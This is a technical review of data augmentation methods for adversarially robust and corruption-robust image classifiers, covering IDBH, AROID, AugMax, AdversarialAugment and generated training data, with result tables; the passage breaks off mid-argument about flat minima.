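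Data augmentation is the usual way to reduce overfitting, but Rice and colleagues found that it worked less well than early stopping in adversarial training. They tried Cutout and mixup at several strengths. At the end of training, the best settings reached 51.2% robust accuracy with Cutout and 50.9% with mixup, both lower than early stopping with ordinary flips and crops. Weak settings did not prevent overfitting, and strong ones made the training images too hard to fit.

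### Why ordinary augmentation often failed

Studies of AutoAugment in adversarial training reached contradictory results, partly because some measured robustness with weak attacks. One early study found a large gain in robust accuracy under PGD. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, reproduced that gain, but their ResNet-18 ended training at 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, barely above the 48.2% from flips and crops with early stopping.

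Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, even found a loss. In their training recipe, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 48.1% with ResNet-18 and from 55.6% to 54.0% with Wide-ResNet-34-10, while clean accuracy hardly changed. They suggest two reasons:

- Adversarial training already demands more of a network than ordinary training, which leaves less capacity for learning varied images.
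- An attack works on pixel values. A recoloured car may still look like a car to the network, but the pixel changes that fool it can be quite different from those that work on the original photograph.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) made augmentation more useful by combining it with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. Averaging works best when successive versions of the network are about equally robust but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes averaging less effective because later versions are less robust. With weight averaging, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, beat the usual crops by 3.1 points on Wide-ResNet-28-10, while Mixup gained only 0.9 points.

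Addepalli and colleagues' method, DAJAT, instead gives simple and complex augmentations separate normalisation layers, much as AdvProp does for clean and attacked images. It trains on one cropped and flipped copy of each image and usually two copies altered by AutoAugment, and an extra loss term encourages similar predictions for all three. It uses only two attack steps per copy, so a training epoch takes about as long as it does with a standard ten-step method. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DAJAT reached 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.0% on clean images, compared with 49.7% and 80.4% for a strong baseline trained for the same number of epochs.

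The separate layers were essential. In a version with three AutoAugment copies, sharing one set of layers reduced robust accuracy from 51.8% to 43.6%. The evidence that AutoAugment itself made the networks more robust is weaker. Addepalli and colleagues report that using AutoAugment for the second copy of each image, instead of only flips and crops for both copies, raised robust accuracy from 49.9% to 51.3% in one experiment but left it almost unchanged in another (51.3% without AutoAugment and 51.2% with it). The gain in clean accuracy was more consistent, between 1.2 and 1.7 points.

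### Diversity and the right amount of hardness

Li and Spratling asked which properties of an augmentation matter in adversarial training. They measured hardness by how much easier an augmentation makes a network to attack:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

The network in this formula is adversarially trained without augmentation. Its robust accuracy was 46.9% on the original images and about 30% on images rotated by 15 degrees, so this rotation has a hardness of roughly 1.56. The researchers set the strengths of 12 transformations to match in hardness at each level, then trained a separate network with each transformation at each level.

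Robust overfitting generally shrank as hardness increased, but the network didn't always improve. Mild versions of a few transformations improved both clean and robust accuracy. At moderate hardness, clean accuracy usually fell while robust accuracy kept rising. Beyond that, both fell because the network could no longer fit its training images. The hardness scale is imperfect, since shifting an image further increased its hardness without producing a clear trend in the results.

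Diversity had almost no such drawback. Li and Spratling varied it while keeping average hardness roughly constant:

- Drawing from up to ten types of transformation, instead of always using the same one, improved both clean and robust accuracy.
- Covering or cropping a random part of each image worked much better than always choosing the same place.
- Mixing weak and strong versions raised clean accuracy for nearly every transformation, but robust accuracy for only three.

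Two other papers support the finding about diversity. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) restricted RandAugment to one operation at a time, on a version of CIFAR-10 where some classes have far fewer images than others. Only contrast changes improved robust accuracy. Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize clearly reduced it, yet including them in the full mixture helped. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) found that newer augmentations designed for robustness worked only when combined with classical ones such as flips and rotations.

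Li and Spratling used their findings to design an augmentation called IDBH, for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". It flips the image, crops it, changes its colour or shape, then erases a random patch, each with its own probability. For the crop, they introduced Cropshift, which removes a random number of rows and columns from each side and places the rest at a random position. They chose the strengths and probabilities with a grid search over 80 combinations of settings. The policy stays fixed throughout training and is the same for every image.

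These are their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, and Wide-ResNet-34-1 is a very narrow network.

| Augmentation | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust at best epoch | ResNet-18, robust at last epoch | Wide-ResNet-34-1, robust at best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.50 | 48.21 | 42.46 | 45.11 |
| Cutout | 83.35 | 49.18 | 47.75 | 45.22 |
| AutoAugment | 83.41 | 49.15 | 48.71 | 42.62 |
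| TrivialAugment | 81.68 | 48.83 | 48.62 | 42.06 |
| IDBH | 83.96 | 50.74 | 49.99 | 46.15 |

AutoAugment and TrivialAugment helped the ResNet-18 a little but made the narrow network about 3 points worse, presumably because they were too hard for it. The best Cutout patch size was 8 by 8 pixels for the narrow network and 20 by 20 for the ResNet-18. A policy tuned for one network may therefore work badly for another, which is a reasonable argument for learning the policy during training.

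IDBH reduced robust overfitting but did not eliminate it. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) combined IDBH with a modified training recipe and reached 51.54% robust accuracy at both the best and the last epoch.

### How AROID chooses an augmentation

Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, replaced this fixed policy with a policy network that takes each image as input. It has four outputs, for flipping, cropping, colour or shape changes, and erasing. Each output gives a probability to every available operation and strength, including the option of doing nothing. Training then goes as follows:

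1. For the first five epochs, the target network trains without augmentation and the policy network doesn't train at all, because the target network is still changing too fast.
2. After that, the program draws one option from each of the four outputs for every training image and applies them in order.
3. PGD attacks the altered image for ten steps, and the target network trains on the result.
4. Every five training steps, the policy network gets an update. The program draws eight different augmentations for each image in a batch, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely.

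The target network is thus trained against two adversaries, one that selects the visible alteration and one that selects the invisible pixel changes. In LAS-AT, the second network instead sets the strength of the pixel attack, which is the only change made to the image.

The score has two parts. Let $\hat{x}$ be the augmented version of image $x$, and let $\rho(\hat{x})$ be that version after a quick two-step PGD attack. Vulnerability is the amount by which the attack raises the target network's loss:

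$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = L_{\text{target}}(\rho(\hat{x})) - L_{\text{target}}(\hat{x})$$

Affinity measures how far the augmentation has moved the image from the original data. It uses a separate network, trained beforehand on unaltered images without attacks and then frozen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aff}} = L_{\text{frozen}}(\hat{x}) - L_{\text{frozen}}(x)$$

The score is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aff}}$, where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the augmentations milder. (Despite the name, a high affinity value means that the image has become less like the originals.)

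Adversarial AutoAugment rewards the loss itself, whereas AROID rewards only the increase that an attack causes. The following made-up figures show the difference for $\lambda = 0.3$:

| Altered image | Loss before attack | Loss after attack | Vulnerability | Affinity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted car | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Nearly blank image | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | −0.49 |

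A reward for plain loss would favour a nearly blank image. AROID scores such an image low on vulnerability because the network was already failing on it before the attack, and the affinity term lowers the score further. TeachAugment's teacher also penalises unrecognisable images, but it keeps learning along with the target network. AROID's frozen network has never trained on augmented images, so it may well penalise some harmless changes too.

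The third term, diversity, applies directly to the probabilities of each output. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{C}\Big[-\sum_{p_i < l} \log p_i + \sum_{p_j > u} \log p_j\Big]$$

where $C$ is the number of options outside the limits $l$ and $u$. Lowering this penalty raises probabilities that are too small and reduces those that are too large. For convolutional networks, the limits are 0.9 and 4 times the average probability. Cropping has 16 options with an average probability of 6.25%, so the limits are about 5.6% and 25%. If every option stayed above the lower limit, none could exceed 16%, which is still close to an even choice. The penalty is soft, though, and the learned policies do break the limits.

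The policy network minimises the diversity penalty, weighted by $\beta = 0.8$, minus the average score. Like Adversarial AutoAugment, AROID estimates the gradient of the score with REINFORCE. For a batch of $B$ images and $T = 8$ augmentations per image, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_{i,t}-\bar{R}_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_{i,t}\mid x_i)$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the score of augmentation $\tau_{i,t}$ on image $x_i$, and the baseline $\bar{R}_i$ is the average score of that image's eight augmentations. Some images are easy to attack under any augmentation, and subtracting each image's average score removes this difference between images.

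The policy network also gets far more feedback than the one in Adversarial AutoAugment. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images produces about 15 million scores for the first network, compared with 1,600 average losses for the other. With that much feedback, it can learn a strong preference, so the restraints on it matter more.

### Results

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. Networks whose names start with "ViT" are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

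| Dataset and network | Flips and crops | AutoAugment | IDBH | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 85.83 / 52.26 | 87.71 / 54.60 | 88.61 / 55.29 | 88.99 / 55.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/4 | 83.04 / 46.72 | 81.96 / 47.47 | 85.09 / 49.63 | 87.34 / 51.25 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 61.44 / 27.98 | 64.10 / 29.08 | 60.93 / 29.03 | 64.44 / 29.75 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 92.73 / 66.47 | 95.13 / 67.60 | 95.20 / 69.93 | 94.88 / 71.32 |
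| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 71.22 / 36.22 | 70.42 / 37.80 | – | 71.62 / 40.40 |

AROID had the highest robust accuracy in every row and usually the highest clean accuracy too. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, but the 4.2-point lead over flips and crops is large. On CIFAR-10, AROID also cut the fall in robust accuracy between the best and last epochs from 5.6 points to 0.9. Using a bigger network helped much less. A Wide-ResNet with 42% more weights, trained with flips and crops, reached only 53.0%.

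The lead over IDBH is less certain. In their own paper, Li and Spratling reported 55.83% for IDBH on Wide-ResNet-34-10, almost the same as AROID's 55.91%. They had also searched for IDBH's settings without optimising them for that network, whereas Li and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each combination of network and dataset. CutMix with weight averaging reached 56.03%, but AROID reached 56.67% when it also used weight averaging.

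All these figures come from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on the test images, which makes every method look better than it is. The effect is probably small, since Rice and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 points between choosing the epoch with test images and choosing it with separate held-out images.

### Which parts of AROID matter?

Li and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

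| Augmentation | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 82.50 | 48.21 |
| Uniform random choice from AROID's operations | 81.00 | 49.18 |
| IDBH | 84.23 | 50.47 |
| AROID | 84.68 | 50.57 |
| AROID without vulnerability | 83.50 | 49.95 |
| AROID without affinity | 82.03 | 49.41 |
| AROID without diversity | 73.88 | 22.47 |

Learning the policy raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.7 points over uniform random choice. This is better evidence for learning than Adversarial AutoAugment provided. But uniform choice is a weak baseline, because it uses the strongest and most harmful settings as often as any others. IDBH, which also picks augmentations at random but from a tuned range, came within 0.1 points of AROID. RandAugment had similarly performed about as well as AutoAugment in ordinary training.

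The vulnerability term, the adversarial part of the method, accounts for only 0.6 points of robustness. Without it, the policy network is not rewarded for finding hard images, only for choosing varied augmentations that the frozen network still classifies well. That version was still 0.8 points more robust than choosing augmentations uniformly. Removing the affinity term lowered robustness more, by 1.2 points. AROID seems to benefit more from avoiding bad augmentations than from finding those that make the network most vulnerable.

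Without the diversity penalty, the target network ended up far less robust than with plain flips and crops. The policy network put nearly all its probability on a few options, and since REINFORCE learns only from options it samples, it could not return to the others. This collapse matches in practice Blaas and colleagues' result that an exact adversary settles on a single policy. The exact weight of the penalty made little difference as long as it was above zero.

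The learned policies varied with the image, mainly in how much they erased and less in how they changed colour and shape. Flips and crops were much the same for every image. A policy network with only 80,000 weights did almost as well as one with 11 million (50.25% and 50.57%), so what it learns about individual images must be fairly simple.

The augmentations also became harder during training, as in Adversarial AutoAugment. On the Wide-ResNet, however, Li and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.2 and then 0.1 along with the learning rate, so the restraint loosened on a fixed schedule. The increase in hardness is therefore weak evidence that the policy network was responding to the target network.

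Saved policies keep most of the benefit of policies trained live alongside the network, and the benefit carries over to other networks and datasets. Li and colleagues saved the policy network at each epoch of one run and used these copies to train a new network. On CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet-34-10, robust accuracy was 55.61%, compared with 55.91% for live training. Policies from the ResNet-18 gave the vision transformer 50.70% instead of 51.25%, and policies from CIFAR-10 gave 29.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.75% for live ones.

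### The cost of the search

AROID is far cheaper to set up than the earlier searches. Li and colleagues list these costs for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Method | Hours | Processor | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | P100 | 49.20 |
| IDBH | 413 | A100 | 50.47 |
| AROID | 9.5 | A100 | 50.57 |
| AROID, fewer samples and updates | 6.2 | A100 | 50.52 |

The AutoAugment figure is for an older, slower processor and a search that optimized clean accuracy. IDBH's search trained one network for each of its 80 combinations, which works out to about 5.2 hours per network.

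AROID's 9.5 hours appear to include training the target network. Li and colleagues estimate that the policy network adds at most 44% to the computation of adversarial training, or about 10% with fewer samples and updates. The version with fewer samples and updates took about two thirds as long as the full one, but it should have taken about a quarter as long if the table counted only this extra work. If the 9.5 hours do include training, AROID took some 4.3 hours longer than a single ordinary run. IDBH's search would then save time overall only after about 95 networks, assuming its policy suits them all. For someone who needs one robust network for a new dataset, AROID is clearly faster.

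### Generated images reduce the benefit

If robust overfitting comes from having too few images, more images should cure it directly. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested this with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures step by step. They trained it on CIFAR-10 alone and mixed its pictures with the real ones. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, so training took no longer apart from the work of generating them. The robust accuracies of Wide-ResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack were:

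| Generated images available | Best epoch (%) | Last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting no longer occurred, and robust accuracy was already 8 points higher than with none. No augmentation method in this report improves robust accuracy nearly as much on CIFAR-10.

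With a million generated images, none of the other augmentations tested improved on flips and crops. Flips and crops gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 63.30% for Cutout, 63.24% for IDBH, 63.12% for RandAugment, 62.86% for AutoAugment and 62.81% for CutMix. The standard deviation between runs was 0.12 points, so Cutout and IDBH were about level with flips and crops, and AutoAugment and CutMix were probably slightly harmful.

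Similarly, with 50 million generated images, AROID raised robust accuracy from 63.39% to 63.56% and clean accuracy from 92.06% to 92.28%. Li and colleagues explain that AROID works by reducing robust overfitting, which the extra data had already done.

This can't be the whole explanation, because AROID still raised robust accuracy from 57.95% to 61.49% when training included 500,000 extra real photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues saw no robust overfitting with an extra set of the same size, although they used a different network and training recipe. The extra photographs come from outside CIFAR-10 and a classifier guessed their labels, so they may be a poorer substitute for CIFAR-10 training data than good generated images are.

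A diffusion model is also a kind of learned augmentation, but it learns to imitate the training data, which is nearly the opposite of an adversary's goal. Wang and colleagues found that the closest imitations worked best. When they cut the number of generation steps from 20 to five, the images became much less realistic and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

The highest scores have come from generated data and large networks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy. They used 50 million generated images, a very large Wide-ResNet and ordinary flips and crops, with no learned augmentation policy. The previous leaders among models without outside data also used diffusion models. The robust CIFAR-10 models in the 2026 VanillaBench comparison reached at most 64% at this budget, so that comparison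 doesn't seem to include the strongest networks.

Augmentation has more room to help on ImageNet, because good large images are harder to generate. Li and colleagues cite research on ordinary training in which adding more than about 1.2 million generated images reduced accuracy at high resolutions. AROID's 4.2-point gain on ImageNet is therefore perhaps its most useful result, though nobody seems to have tested whether the gain remains when generated images are added. AROID also falls short of the best published ImageNet result that Li and colleagues knew of, which used a heavy mixture of RandAugment, CutMix, mixup and random erasing, again without a learned policy.

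## Does adversarial augmentation help with natural changes in images?

Adversarial augmentation can improve a network's performance on images with blur or snow, or images of an unfamiliar city, but most of the benefit seems to come from training on more varied images rather than from choosing the hardest ones. In AugMax, which has the cleanest comparison, the adversary adds about one percentage point of accuracy on corrupted images. In a wider set of tests with generated weather and lighting, training on hard images was no better on average than training on random ones.

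### Why a worst-case search might help or mislead

A driving system trained on clear photographs will eventually encounter fog. Its accuracy under adversarial attack underestimates how well it will cope, while its accuracy on clean images overestimates it. The developers may also not know whether to expect a change in weather, camera or country.

A worst-case search can help by finding changes that random augmentation rarely produces. Suppose 2% of random changes look like fog, and those are the hardest for the network. If the program draws ten random changes for each image and trains on the hardest, about 18% of the training images will look foggy instead of 2%.

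But the hardest changes may not be the likely ones. Suppose another 10% of the alterations invert the colours, which raises the loss even more but almost never happens outdoors. The same search then inverts 65% of the training images and makes only 7% look foggy. That is still more fog than random choice would give, but the network spends most of its training on a change it will almost never face.

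### AugMax: random operations, adversarial mixing

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, limit this risk by leaving most choices to chance. Their starting point is AugMix, a random method that works as follows:

1. The program makes three altered copies of an image, each with one to three random operations at random strengths. The operations come from AutoAugment, minus those that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C.
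2. It blends the three copies with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original image in a random proportion.

If $c_i(x)$ is the $i$-th altered copy, the final image is

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

where $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. AugMax keeps the first step but chooses $m$ and $w$ to raise the loss. A blend changes smoothly with its weights, so the adversary can use gradients and doesn't need REINFORCE. It takes up to ten gradient steps (five on ImageNet) and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the blend. The network then trains on

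$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12 L(f_\theta(x^*),y) + \tfrac12 L(f_\theta(x),y) + \lambda\, L_c\Big], \qquad x^* = \text{the blend with the worst } m, w$$

The last term, $L_c$, penalises the network when its predictions differ across the original image, an AugMix version and the AugMax version. AugMix uses a similar penalty.

Wang and colleagues also changed the network's normalisation, because AugMax images differ so much from one another. Half the features in each layer go through separate batch normalisation for clean and altered images, as in AdvProp. The other half go through instance normalisation, which normalises each image by its own statistics.

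The table gives accuracy on corrupted test images, in per cent:

| Test images | Network | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 74.75 | 89.49 | 90.36 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNeXt-29 | 71.70 | 89.08 | 92.11 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-29 | 47.76 | 65.37 | 68.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 23.91 | 36.85 | 38.67 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 30.91 | 34.58 | 35.01 |

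AugMax beat AugMix in every comparison, but AugMix's random mixing already gave most of the improvement. The lead was smallest on ImageNet, where AugMax also lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. An ImageNet epoch took only about 1.5 times as long with AugMax as with AugMix, compared with ten times as long for standard adversarial training.

Part of the lead comes from the new normalisation layer. With Wide-ResNet-40-2, averaged over three runs, the accuracies were:

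| Method | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ordinary batch normalisation | 89.01 | 64.56 |
| AugMix, new layer | 89.74 | 65.02 |
| AugMax, separate batch normalisation only | 89.60 | 65.06 |
| AugMax, new layer | 90.67 | 66.35 |

When AugMix and AugMax use the same layer, AugMax's adversary adds 0.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C. This comparison isolates the adversary's effect better than the ones for Adversarial AutoAugment, because AugMix and AugMax draw their operations in the same way. The consistency penalty matters more than the adversary. Reducing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 10 to 1 lowered AugMax's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90.67% to 88.89%, slightly below AugMix.

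A second ablation, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, varied what the adversary controls:

| Adversary's choice | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation beyond flips and shifts | 77.99 | 48.46 |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.23 | 62.67 |
| Mixing weights (AugMax) | 78.52 | 64.02 |
| Strengths of the operations | 72.36 | 56.89 |
| Strengths and mixing weights, plus an attack that warps the image | 56.61 | 38.65 |
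| Every pixel value (PGD training) | 60.94 | 47.71 |

Choosing the worst of just five random sets of strengths scored almost six points lower than AugMix on corrupted images. The fully adversarial version did worse than no augmentation, although its extra warping attack makes it a rather extreme case. AugMax's adversary can do less damage because it can only blend the original image with three randomly augmented copies, so if all three are mild, the worst blend is mild too.

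AugMax also did better than AugMix on two other kinds of change on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs, and from 54.3% to 63.2% under the worst of ten random rotations and shifts.

### AdversarialAugment: altering another network's weights

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, do without a list of operations. Their method, AdversarialAugment, passes each image through a network that outputs another image, such as EDSR, which was built to sharpen low-resolution pictures. Small changes to that network's weights produce colour shifts, blur or grid patterns in its output. The adversary searches for the changes that most confuse the classifier:

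$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \nu \|\phi_i\| \text{ for every layer } i} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the image-to-image network, $\phi_i$ contains the weights of its $i$-th layer, and $\delta_i$ is the change to them. With $\nu = 0.015$, each layer's weights can change by at most 1.5% of their overall size. If the output still differs too much from the original image, as measured by SSIM, the program blends it back towards the original. The garlic study also used SSIM in its penalty.

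DeepAugment, the random counterpart, applies hand-written distortions to the weights and activations of two such networks, with 17 kinds for EDSR and nine for the other.

Calian and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method is consistent, meaning that its error on corrupted images goes to zero as the training set grows. The proof covers problems with two classes and assumes that training solves both sides of the minimax problem exactly. It has three further conditions:

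- The altered image-to-image network can produce every corruption that will occur in use.
- None of the corruptions it produces changes the correct label.
- Some setting of the classifier's weights gives the right answer on every image.

DeepAugment is consistent under the same conditions, so the theorem gives the adversary no advantage when data are unlimited. The methods can differ when the random draws don't match how often each corruption occurs in use. If a certain blur makes up 20% of corruptions in use but only 0.1% of the random draws, random training hardly prepares the classifier for it. If the worst-case loss is low, the loss on that blur is also low, however rarely it is drawn.

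The first two conditions are hard to meet, so Calian and colleagues also derive a weaker result. Let $\gamma$ be the share of images too close to the boundary between two classes, and $q$ the share of future corruptions that the method covers without changing labels. With unlimited data, the error is at most $\gamma + 1 - q$. If 2% of images are too close and the method covers 95% of corruptions, the error is at most 7%.

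To check coverage, they adjusted the weights of EDSR until its output resembled each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The average SSIM was 0.91, but the match was poor for brightness and snow. They mildly penalized large weight changes instead of applying the 1.5% limit, so coverage during training may be narrower.

In the results below, AdversarialAugment used EDSR on CIFAR-10 and four image-to-image networks on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C score divides each error by the error of AlexNet, an old network, so AlexNet would score 100. Lower is better in the first two columns.

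| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet-C score | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack, budget 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 29.37 | 82.40 | 0.47 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 77.12 | 7.17 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 73.04 | 23.55 |
| AdversarialAugment | 15.47 | 75.03 | 41.13 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99 | 70.05 | 23.21 |
| All three | 7.83 | 62.90 | 49.95 |

On its own, AdversarialAugment did worse than DeepAugment on both corruption benchmarks and worse than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. Adding it to the two random methods improved the CIFAR-10-C result by only 0.16 points, enough to set a record at the time. ImageNet-C improved much more, but mostly on digital corruptions such as pixelation and JPEG compression, where the error fell from 59.1% to 44.3%. The error under weather corruptions barely changed (44.7% and 44.9%).

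The combination also did worse on new, undamaged photographs, but it did better on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected in much the same way as the first, accuracy was 63.0% with flips and crops, 60.1% with AugMix and DeepAugment, and 57.6% with all three. On ImageNet-R, which contains the renditions, the corresponding accuracies were 18.0%, 22.3% and 27.8%.

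AdversarialAugment clearly resists pixel attacks better than the random methods do, even though its adversary never changes pixels directly. It still doesn't replace adversarial training against pixel attacks, which reached 78.2% at the same budget. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 also reduced the CIFAR-10-C error to 17.4%, close to AdversarialAugment's. Wang and colleagues saw no such benefit from PGD training on CIFAR-100, so the effect of training against pixel attacks on corruption robustness seems to depend on the norm, the budget and the dataset.

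### Preparing for unseen domains

A new city or a different style of handwriting changes images in ways that are hard to list in advance. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, invent such domains by moving the training images step by step towards higher loss. They limit how far an image may move in the network's last hidden layer, not in its pixels. Colouring in a grey digit changes every pixel but should leave those features much the same. The loss becomes

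$$\phi_\gamma(x_0,y) = \max_x \Big\{ L(x,y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|z(x)-z(x_0)\|^2 \Big\}$$

where $z(x)$ denotes the features and a smaller $\gamma$ allows larger changes. The procedure alternates slowly. The network trains for 100 steps, 15 gradient steps then turn each sampled image into a harder one, and the program adds the new images to the training set. Further rounds start from the images of the previous round, so they can move further from the originals.

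When $\gamma$ is large, the loss is nearly linear over the small distance an image can move. The best move is then $\nabla_z L/\gamma$, and the maximum is about

$$L(x_0,y) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|\nabla_z L\|^2$$

Volpi and colleagues write $1/\gamma$, but the factor of one half in their distance makes it $1/(2\gamma)$. The extra term is close to zero for images that the network classifies with full confidence, so this adversary also has little effect once the network fits its training data perfectly.

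Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other digit datasets. Accuracy improved on house numbers, on digits with coloured backgrounds and on computer-generated digits. It fell on USPS, a set of scanned digits that closely resembles MNIST. They explain that their method trains for domains far from MNIST and doesn't cover those close to it.

They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated street scenes from one place in one season or weather condition, then tested them on scenes from other places and conditions. Their method usually beat ordinary training, and always did when the training images showed night. A network trained only on dark scenes relies heavily on darkness, and the adversary probably reduces that reliance.

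These experiments compare the method with ordinary training and standard regularisation, but not with random colour changes, which might well have fixed much of the problem with night scenes.

The right $\gamma$ is also unknown when the new domain is unknown. For digits, Volpi and colleagues trained seven networks with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident one for each test image, but accuracy on USPS still did not improve.

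### Generating snow, haze and glare

If developers know what kind of change to expect, they can model it. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generative network on two unlabelled sets of photographs, for example with and without snow, which need not show the same scenes. The trained network $G(x,\delta)$ adds snow to image $x$, and the eight numbers in $\delta$ control how the snow looks. They then train the classifier with the per-example objective from adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses $\delta$ instead of a pixel change.

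Robey and colleagues compared three ways of choosing $\delta$. Random choice trains on several random versions of each image. Worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ random versions and keeps the hardest. The gradient method adjusts $\delta$ step by step to raise the loss. The table shows four of their 16 comparisons and the average over all 16, as percentage accuracy on images with the change:

| Change | Ordinary training | Random | Worst-of-$k$ | Gradient |
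|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright house numbers | 30.5 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| Bright German traffic signs | 40.3 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| Traffic signs in snow | 52.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Traffic signs in haze | 57.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| Average of 16 comparisons | 57.4 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 71.3 |

Each method won five comparisons, and all three tied in the last. The gradient method won on haze and rain, and by a wide margin on bright German signs, but lost by 17 to 19 points on house numbers. There is no clear pattern in which method wins. The generated images raised accuracy by about 17 points on average, and keeping the hardest ones instead of random ones added another 0.3. The comparison with ordinary training is somewhat unfair, because the generative network had learned from images with the natural change and the ordinary classifier had not.

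Two details complicate the comparison between random and worst-of-$k$. Random choice trains on $k$ altered copies of each image, while worst-of-$k$ trains on only one, and extra copies help by themselves. The published worst-of-$k$ algorithm also keeps the draw with the highest total loss over a whole batch, instead of choosing separately for each image, which makes the adversary much weaker. With ten draws and 64 images per batch, it would raise the average loss by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 for per-image selection. Per-image selection might therefore have done better, or it might have picked implausible snow.

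Worst-of-$k$ did well when the test images were more extreme than anything in training. Robey and colleagues learned a model of mild haze, trained a classifier with it, and tested on the heaviest haze. Accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images with mild haze. They did not report results for random choice in this test, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the adversary.

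For ImageNet, they used random choice, which raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened images and from 16.3% to 36.0% on frosty ones. They report that AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the five corruptions. Guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%, so the AugMix baseline probably failed to train properly. On fog, where AugMix did work, it beat their method, 29.1% to 24.6%.

This approach needs example images of the expected change, so it doesn't solve Volpi and colleagues' problem, in which the change isn't known in advance. Robey's 2024 thesis extends it to unseen domains by learning how the available training domains differ from one another.

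### Why do some augmentations help with several changes?

Yoo and Yoon's claim that altered images close to the originals bring broad robustness rests on the idea of flat minima. A trained network sits at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small change to an image has much the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. If the output is simply $w \cdot x$, changing the image by $\delta$ adds $w\cdot\delta$, and changing the weights by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta\cdot x$. The two can be made equal.
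2. If augmentation covers every direction around each image, and the loss is low on all those versions, it must also be low for a range of nearby weights.
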